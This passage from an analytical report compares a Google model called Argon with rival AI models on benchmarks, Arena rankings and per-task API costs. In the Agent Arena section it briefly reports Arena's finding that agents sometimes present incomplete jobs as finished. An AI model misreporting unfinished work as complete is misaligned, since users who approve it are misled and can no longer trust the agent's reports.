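At launch Argon led this index with 68.90, about 1.9 points ahead of second place, but reports disagree about which model came second. Actu Alt Plus, working from Google's table, lists Opus 5.5 with 67.0. The Stochastic Parrot lists Sonnet 5.5, which Google's table left out, with 67.04. Both scores can be right, and if Google rounded to one decimal place, Opus scored between 66.95 and 67.05, so the two were nearly level and Sonnet was most likely second. Sonnet was also ahead of Opus in Vals AI's November results, with 69.45 to 68.70.

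By 25 November Argon had fallen to sixth of 43 models. Three of the five models ahead of it (Fable 5.2, Neon and Carbon) came out after Argon, but Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 did not. Argon went from 1.9 points ahead of Sonnet to 2.1 points behind. The most likely cause is a change in the tests, because Vals AI released version 2.2 of the index on 19 October. For example, the index now uses version 2.1 of the Finance Agent test, whereas Google's table used version 2.

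Four of the tests in the index also appear in Google's table, so Vals AI's newer results are a useful check on it:

| Test | Google's table | Vals AI, 25 November |
|---|---|---|
| Harvey's legal test | Argon 19.6, best rival 6.7 | Argon 27.1, Opus 5.5 9.2, Astra 7.1 |
| Finance Agent | Argon 65.4, Opus 5.5 at least 2 points behind | Argon 67.7, Opus 5.5 67.8, Astra 60.4 |
| Vibe Code Bench | Argon 91.9, best rival 90.3 | Argon 75.4, Opus 5.5 78.5, Astra 77.5 |
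| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Argon 57.4, Opus 5.5 66.4, Astra 58.2 | Argon 57.6, Opus 5.5 65.2, Astra 59.6 |

Argon kept its large lead on legal work, where its score of 27.1 was the best among the 15 highest-ranked models. Its lead over Opus 5.5 in financial research disappeared, and it now trails both rivals on Vibe Code Bench, where it had narrowly led. Scores on Vibe Code Bench are much lower than before, so Vals AI seems to be using a harder version. That doesn't make Google's original numbers wrong, but a 1.6-point lead that one revision can reverse isn't a good reason to choose Argon for building web applications.

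On Terminal-Bench, Vals AI's score for Opus 5.5 is close to those in Google's table and on the public leaderboard. Artificial Analysis's 60% therefore looks like the outlier, so Argon's true deficit on this test is probably closer to 8 points than to 3.

### Agent Arena

Arena, formerly LMArena, ranks models by their results in actual use. In its Agent Mode, people bring their own tasks, and the site assigns a model at random. Arena (2026) counted 160,480 tasks in one week around the leaderboard's launch in June. About 26% involved writing or debugging code. Research, planning, work with images and video, and writing documents each made up roughly a tenth.

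When Argon joined, the ranking combined five signals from these sessions:

- **Confirmed success:** whether the user's last click on a task was "approve" or "disapprove".
- **Praise and complaint:** whether the user's praise outnumbered their complaints.
- **Steerability:** how well the model did what the user wanted without repeated corrections.
- **Command-line errors:** how well the model recovered from its own faulty commands, and from 12 October how rarely it made them.
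- **Invented tools:** whether the model tried to use a tool that didn't exist.

For each signal, Arena takes a model's average result and subtracts the average across all models, with each model counting equally. It then averages the five differences and calls the result net improvement. Suppose three models have success rates of 70%, 60% and 50%. The average is 60%, so their scores are +10, 0 and −10. If a fourth model joins with 40%, the average falls to 55%, and the first three now score +15, +5 and −5, though their success rates haven't changed. Their order stays the same, but scores from different months aren't comparable.

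Two of the five signals concern errors in using tools. A model could do well on both and still write a poor report.

Arena added Argon on 30 September, so Arena's users were among the few outsiders to work with the model before its general release. Argon ranked eighth on 1 October, after 3,417 sessions, and tenth a day later, after 10,030 sessions, when its rank could still have been anywhere from fourth to 14th. By 14 October it was fifth, just behind Astra and just ahead of Sonnet 5.5, according to 凤凰网's *Gemini 4发布！性价比“斩杀”GPT-6和Opus 5.5，重回御三家* (2026).

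A model's early rank moves this much partly by chance. Unlike on a fixed test, models on Agent Arena get different tasks, so one may get a simple spreadsheet while another gets a badly broken website. Random assignment evens this out only over many sessions, and not every session produces every signal. If one session in ten ended with a click on "approve" or "disapprove", and half of those were approvals, the standard error of Argon's approval rate would be about 2.7 points after 3,417 sessions and 1.6 points after 10,030.

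The leading models can be closer together than that. In the second half of October, Opus 5.5 had a net improvement of 20.35%, Astra 15.15% and GPT-6.1 Sol 13.72%, according to Arena's *Net Improvement x Cost/task from real Agent Mode tasks*. Astra and Sol were only 1.4 points apart. Arena also gives recent sessions more weight, so the ranking stays current but older sessions do less to steady it.

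Ranks also change when Arena adds models or changes how it measures them. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol joined on 2 October, the day Argon fell from eighth to tenth. If both entered above Argon, they account for the whole drop. On 12 October, two days before Argon ranked fifth, Arena changed the command-line signal. The old version covered only sessions in which something had gone wrong, so a model that made no mistakes got no credit. Arena said many models shifted as a result, and Argon may have been one of them.

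Argon ranked first on steerability, its best signal. Arena had redefined this signal too, on the day it added Argon. The old version measured only whether a model fixed a mistake after the user pointed it out, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to succeed. The new version covers every turn that Arena can judge and counts repeated corrections more heavily. First place is a better result under the new definition because it means users seldom had to correct Argon or repeat themselves.

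Argon is easy to correct in conversation, but it trailed several other models on HANDBOOK.md, a test in which models do office tasks while following long corporate policies. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* page lists Argon at 36.6%, well behind Opus 5.5 at 52.3%, Sonnet 5.5 at 47.7% and Fable 5.1 at 47.1%. A company that wants an agent to apply a long expenses manual would have reason to be wary.

Agent Arena is the closest thing to a public check on the Google employees' finding that Argon is weaker in real use than on tests. Argon ranked one place behind Astra in mid-October, about where its Intelligence Index score would predict, so the ranking gives no sign that Argon disappoints users more than its rivals do. But this evidence doesn't cover work like the employees' own, because Arena's coding sessions produced roughly 1,000 lines of code on average, a tiny amount compared with Google's codebase.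 Arena also found that agents sometimes present an incomplete job as finished, and a user who doesn't notice may well click "approve".

Arena changed its method again on 18 November. Four days later, Arena's *Coding Index* (2026), based on about 1.06 million sessions, ranked Opus 5.5 second, Sonnet 5.5 third, Astra eighth and Argon below 15th. Argon did slightly better on the signal for completing coding tasks, placing 15th with 1,229, against 1,334 for Opus 5.5 and 1,298 for Astra. Google's own table and version 5 of the Intelligence Index showed the same weakness, but Arena's results come from tasks that users chose themselves.

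### Everyday chat

Arena's chat ranking, Text Arena, uses Elo-style ratings based on users' votes between two models' answers. Arena also corrects for some voter biases, such as a tendency it found in some comparisons to favour the answer on the left.

On 22 November, Arena (2026) ranked Argon second of 427 models, with a rating of 1,520. Carbon led with 1,527, and Opus 5.5 was fifth with 1,507. No OpenAI model was in the top 15, so Argon was at least 27 points ahead of Astra. With these ratings, Argon's answer would beat Opus 5.5's about 52 times in 100 and Astra's at least 54 times in 100.

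Argon's rating was also steady. Arena (2026) rated it 1,521 on 18 November. Neon came out that day and fell from 1,518 to 1,512 over the next four days. Part of that drop may be because Arena changed Neon's listed setting from "high" to "xHigh".

Argon's second place in chat is weak evidence of how well it handles hard work. Fable 5.2, which led both the Vals Index and the Coding Index, was only eighth in chat, one place behind Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 12 points less than Argon on the Intelligence Index, but chat voters would prefer its answer to Argon's about 47 times in 100. Most everyday questions are easy enough for all of these models, so votes probably depend a good deal on tone, clarity and layout. Argon evidently does well on those in conversation, despite the weak presentation of its office files on AA-Briefcase.

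### Epoch, METR, ARC-AGI and Google's own index

Several other measures try to capture general ability, but they do little to place Argon among its rivals.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks without fixed weights like those of the Vals Index. It assumes that a model's expected score on each benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

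Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and s is how steeply scores rise with capability. When C equals D, the model should score 50%. Epoch estimates these numbers together from the results it has, so it can place models tested on different benchmarks on one scale.

According to Epoch's newsletter of 11 November, GPT-6 Astra's score of 169 was the record before Fable 5.2 reached 174, so Argon can't have scored above 169 by then. The scale also suits Argon rather badly because it sums up each model in a single number, while Argon is far ahead of its rivals on legal tasks and behind them on long coding projects. That number would predict too low a score for Argon on legal tasks and too high a score on long coding projects.

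The research organisation METR tests how long a task AI agents can do. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures a task's length by how long it takes a human expert. If a model has a 50% time horizon of two hours, METR predicts that it will succeed half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours, however long the model takes. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR runs each one six times.

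METR doesn't test every model, and its results above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. It added that warning in May with a result for Claude Mythos Preview. The autumn flagships may well score too high for the measure to separate them, in which case a time horizon for Argon wouldn't settle its rank. It could still show whether Argon's trouble with long projects starts earlier than its rivals'.

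ARC-AGI-3 is further from ordinary work. A model must discover the rules of an unfamiliar environment by acting, and the test compares the number of actions it takes with the number a person needed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* found that once Astra understood an environment, it usually worked about as efficiently as a person. The press named 15 rows from Google's table, and none of them is an ARC test, so Google's published case doesn't depend on this ability.

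Google DeepMind also has an internal capability index, on which Argon scored above the earlier trend. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reports that the index had otherwise risen at a steady rate, and that the company credited the higher score to more computing power and organisational investment. The score is consistent with Argon's 23-point gain over Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on the Intelligence Index, but the internal index is Google's measure of its own progress and does not show whether Argon is ahead of competitors' models.

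### Why the places differ

The table shows where Argon and its two main rivals placed in each ranking, with dates. If a ranking lists a model at several settings, the table gives its best place. A dash means the coverage didn't include the model's place.

| Ranking | Date in 2026 | Argon | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vals Index 2.1 | Mid-October | 1st | Probably 3rd | – |
| Vals Index 2.2 | 25 November | 6th | 5th | 11th |
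| Agent Arena | 1 October | 8th | – | – |
| Agent Arena | 2 October | 10th | – | – |
| Agent Arena | 14 October | 5th | – | 4th |
| Arena Coding Index | 22 November | Below 15th | 2nd | 8th |
| Text Arena | 22 November | 2nd | 5th | Below 15th |

The mix of tasks explains most of the November pattern. Argon did best in everyday chat and worst on the ranking based entirely on coding. Its result on the Vals Index, where coding has a little over a third of the weight, falls in between. Opus 5.5's results are nearly the reverse, so the order of the two models depends heavily on how much weight a ranking gives to coding.

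Recalculating the Vals Index with different weights shows how much Argon's rank depends on coding. With the other sectors in their current proportions, Argon leads Opus 5.5 by about 1.2 points outside coding, but it trails by 5.6 on coding. It would therefore rank above Opus 5.5 if coding had less than about 17% of the weight, instead of the current 37%. Argon leads Astra by 7.5 points outside coding and trails by 2.6 on coding, so it would stay ahead until coding had about 75% of the weight.

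If all four sectors counted equally, Argon would move from sixth to third among the 15 highest-ranked models, behind Neon and Carbon. Fable 5.2, which leads the actual index, would be more than 5 points behind Argon because it scores low on legal and tax work. Equal weights are no more correct than GDP weights, and they would make the single tax test count for a quarter of the result. But the size of the US finance industry matters little to a law firm or a tax adviser, who would learn more from the legal and tax scores than from the index.

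This also helps explain why Argon is well ahead of Astra on the Vals Index but only drew level on the Intelligence Index. More than half of the Vals Index is finance, where Argon leads Astra by almost 5 points. Vals AI doesn't test science, which was one of Astra's strengths in Google's table.

Reasoning settings also affect the rankings. On the Coding Index, Opus 5.5 placed second at "max" with 1,380 and fifth at "high" with 1,315. Sonnet 5.5 placed third at "max" with 1,329 and 12th at "high" with 1,244. Because some models appear at several settings, the top 15 there contained only 12 different models. Argon had no setting above "high". Text Arena lists Opus 5.5 only at "high", so Argon's 13-point lead there isn't measured against Opus 5.5 at "max".

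## What Argon costs for the same work

Argon costs about 20% more per task than GPT-6 Astra now that its discount has ended. Artificial Analysis reported on 30 September that Argon matched Astra on the Intelligence Index at 60% of the cost per task "with discounted prices". 智东西 repeated the 60% figure in its headline without mentioning the discount.

### The launch offer

Google set Argon's standard price at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, but halved both for the launch, at first without giving an end date. Radar Digital's *Google releases Gemini 4 Argon and announces API price increase* (2026) reported by 14 October, the day after the general release, that the price would double in December. The offer ended on 30 November, and Faisal (2026), in *Google Doubles Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon Prices as Introductory Rates End*, reported the next day that the higher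 prices had taken effect.

Google Cloud lists these prices per million tokens:

| | Until 30 November | Since 1 December |
|---|---|---|
| Input | $2.00 | $4.00 |
| Cached input | $0.10 | $0.20 |
| Output, including reasoning | $10.00 | $20.00 |
| Slower batch service, input and output | $1.00 and $5.00 | $2.00 and $10.00 |

A customer who can wait for the batch service therefore still pays the launch price. This lowers the bill, but a fair comparison would have to use the rivals' batch prices too.

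Under the offer on Google's cloud platform, customers paid the standard price and got half of their net spending back as credit. The credit was worth less to a company that only wanted to try Argon once.

Google bills reasoning as output, so customers pay for text they may never read. Since 13 November, Google has also charged when a response runs past 32,000 tokens and the request then times out. The charge covers the part of the response that the customer can still retrieve.

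### Output tokens and the rest of the bill

Artificial Analysis averages the cost per task over the index's tests, using the same weights as for the scores. On version 4.3.2, Astra cost $3.26 per task. Argon cost $1.99 at launch prices, 61% of Astra's cost, and $3.98 at standard prices, 122% of Astra's cost. A permanent 18% discount on the standard prices would have made the two cost about the same.

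Argon's tokens are much cheaper than Astra's even now, since Astra costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. But Argon uses far more of them. It wrote about 62,000 output tokens per task, compared with 27,000 for Astra. Multiplying those numbers by the output prices splits each bill in two:

| | Output charge | Input charge | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argon, launch price | $0.62 | $1.37 | $1.99 |
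| Argon, standard price | $1.24 | $2.74 | $3.98 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $1.35 | $1.91 | $3.26 |

Argon writes 2.3 times as much as Astra at 40% of the price per token, so its output charge is still slightly lower. Argon costs more overall because of its input charge. If it had written only 27,000 tokens per task and its input charge had stayed the same, it would have cost $3.28, still 2 cents more than Astra. Shorter output would also have reduced the input charge somewhat, because an agent usually rereads much of what it has already written.

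### Why agents pay for so much input

A language model doesn't retain earlier turns by itself, so at each step the harness resends the instructions, the files the agent has opened and the results of its previous commands. If a job starts with 20,000 tokens and grows by 2,000 with each call, the model processes 3.45 million tokens over 50 calls, although only 118,000 of them are new.

Caching makes this affordable. The company keeps its processed version of the earlier text, so the model doesn't have to work through it again, and charges less for it. Argon's discount on cached input is 95%, up from 90% on Gemini 3.8 Flash. At Argon's standard prices, the input for the 50-call job would cost:

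- $13.80 with no caching
- $1.80 with a 90% discount
- $1.14 with a 95% discount

The last step cuts the input charge by more than a third. Astra has a 90% discount and, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), a 25% surcharge for adding new text to the cache. The same input would cost $4.81 on Astra, more than four times as much as on Argon.

Yet Argon's actual input charge was higher than Astra's. If similar shares of their input came from the cache, Argon must have read about 3.6 to 7 times as many input tokens as Astra. It probably took more turns. Input grows faster than the number of turns, and in the example above, doubling the calls from 50 to 100 raises input 3.4-fold. Astra also uses unusually few turns. On GDPval-AA, the index's test of typical office tasks, it averaged 24 per task, compared with 60 for Claude Fable 5.1.

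The 95% discount gave Argon little advantage over its other main rivals. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*, reported that Anthropic cut its price for cached input on 22 September to $0.20 per million tokens, also 95% below its normal input price. OpenAI introduced the same discount with GPT-6.1 Sol a week later, one day before Google announced Argon.

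### Score against cost

Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) put Sol's cost at $0.72 per task, and Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)* gives $5.98 for Opus. All the costs below come from version 4.3.2 or the closely related 4.3:

| Model | Index score | Cost per task | Compared with Argon at launch | Compared with Argon now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | $5.98 | 3.0 times | 1.5 times |
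| Claude Fable 5.1 | 53 | $7.63 | 3.8 times | 1.9 times |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53 | $3.26 | 1.6 times | 0.8 times |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 52 | $0.72 | 0.4 times | 0.2 times |

Here, one model beats another if it scores at least as high and costs less. During the offer, Argon beat Astra and Fable 5.1, and none of these models beat Argon. Opus 5.5 scored higher but cost three times as much, and Sol was cheaper but scored a point lower. Since 1 December, Astra has beaten Argon, but Argon still beats Fable 5.1. Opus 5.5 also beats Fable 5.1, with a higher score and a lower cost.

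This test treats Sol's 1-point deficit as real, although it could easily be due to chance. A buyer who considers Sol and Argon equally good should have preferred Sol even during the offer, when Argon cost 2.8 times as much, and Argon now costs 5.5 times as much. The 60% headline was correct, but it compared Argon with an expensive rival the day after OpenAI released a much cheaper one with nearly the same score.

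The headline also compared both models at their highest reasoning settings. Astra's cost ranged from $0.82 per task on "low" to $3.26 on "max", so customers willing to accept a slightly lower score could use Astra for less, too.

The choice between Argon and Opus 5.5 is closer. Opus now has the same prices as Argon for input, cached input and output, so it costs more almost entirely because it uses more tokens. It produced 260 million output tokens over the whole index, compared with Argon's 110 million. Opus scores 5 points higher and now costs $2.00 more per task, down from $3.99 more at launch, which makes it easier to justify than it was in October.

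For valuable work, these price differences matter less than the risk of failure. Suppose Argon succeeds on 10 more jobs in every 100 than Sol at some type of work. At the index's average costs, 100 jobs now cost $398 with Argon and $72 with Sol. Argon is worth the extra $326 if each failure costs more than about $33 to fix. A failure that takes a lawyer minutes to fix would cost a law firm more than that, but a company sorting thousands of routine support messages might never have a failure that expensive. The overall index score can't show whether Argon has such an advantage at a particular type of work, so the buyer needs results for that type.

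### Agent Arena's lower costs

Argon compares better in Arena's figures from the second half of October, which are based on users' own tasks. It cost $0.67 per task, about 1.2 times GPT-6.1 Sol's $0.56.

These figures aren't directly comparable with Artificial Analysis's. Many requests on Arena are fairly small, whereas the index includes long office projects, and the harnesses also differ. Comparing Argon's $0.67 from Arena with Sol's $0.72 from the index would make Argon look cheaper, although Sol was cheaper in both sets.

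The ratios within each set are still useful. Argon's cost disadvantage is smaller on Arena, which suggests that it is most expensive, relative to its rivals, on long jobs with many turns. Real Python's results on five small programming tasks are consistent with this. Argon completed them for about a fifth of Astra's cost during the offer, so even at double the price it would still be much cheaper than Astra for short requests.

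But the Arena comparison also dates from the offer period. If Arena calculated Argon's cost at launch prices, the same tasks would now cost about $1.34 each, 2.4 times Sol's October figure.

### Version 5 and later price changes

Version 5 of the index has harder, longer tasks, and costs rose with it. Astra's went from $3.26 to $6.25 per task without any change in its token prices, so costs from different versions don't belong together either. Artificial Analysis used standard prices for Argon and Carbon in this version, although the offer was still running:

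| Model | Version 5 score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon | 61 | About $6.40 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | $7.76 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | $10.04 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57 | $6.25 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 57 | About $0.90 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 50 | $7.68 |

The figures for Neon and GPT-6.2 Sol are estimates. Artificial Analysis put Neon's cost about 17% below Carbon's and GPT-6.2 Sol's at about 15% of GPT-6 Astra's.

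Argon's position is much worse here. Astra scores 7 points higher and costs $1.43 less per task. At its discounted launch prices, Argon would have cost $3.84 per task, less than Astra. GPT-6.1 Sol, which scored 55, probably cost even less, at about $1.40 if the ratio of its cost to Astra's was the same as on the earlier version. Sol would then have beaten Argon on both score and cost, even at Argon's launch prices.

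OpenAI then lowered its prices further. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported on 17 November that GPT-6.2 Astra cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, 20% less than GPT-6 Astra. The price of cached input fell 60%, from $1.00 to $0.40 per million tokens, which matters most for agents on long jobs. The input cost of the 50-call job described above would fall from $4.81 to about $2.50 if OpenAI kept its surcharge on new text.

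GPT-6.2 Sol kept its predecessor's price of $2 and $10 and scored 2 points higher. It now scores 7 points more than Argon and costs about an eighth as much per index task. According to Artificial Analysis, the models with the best score for their cost on 17 November all came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

Google released Neon the next day at $3 for input and $15 for output, both a quarter less than Argon's prices. Neon also scores 11 points higher, so most of Argon's customers would do better to switch. Legal work is an exception, because Argon still beat Neon on Harvey's legal test in late November.
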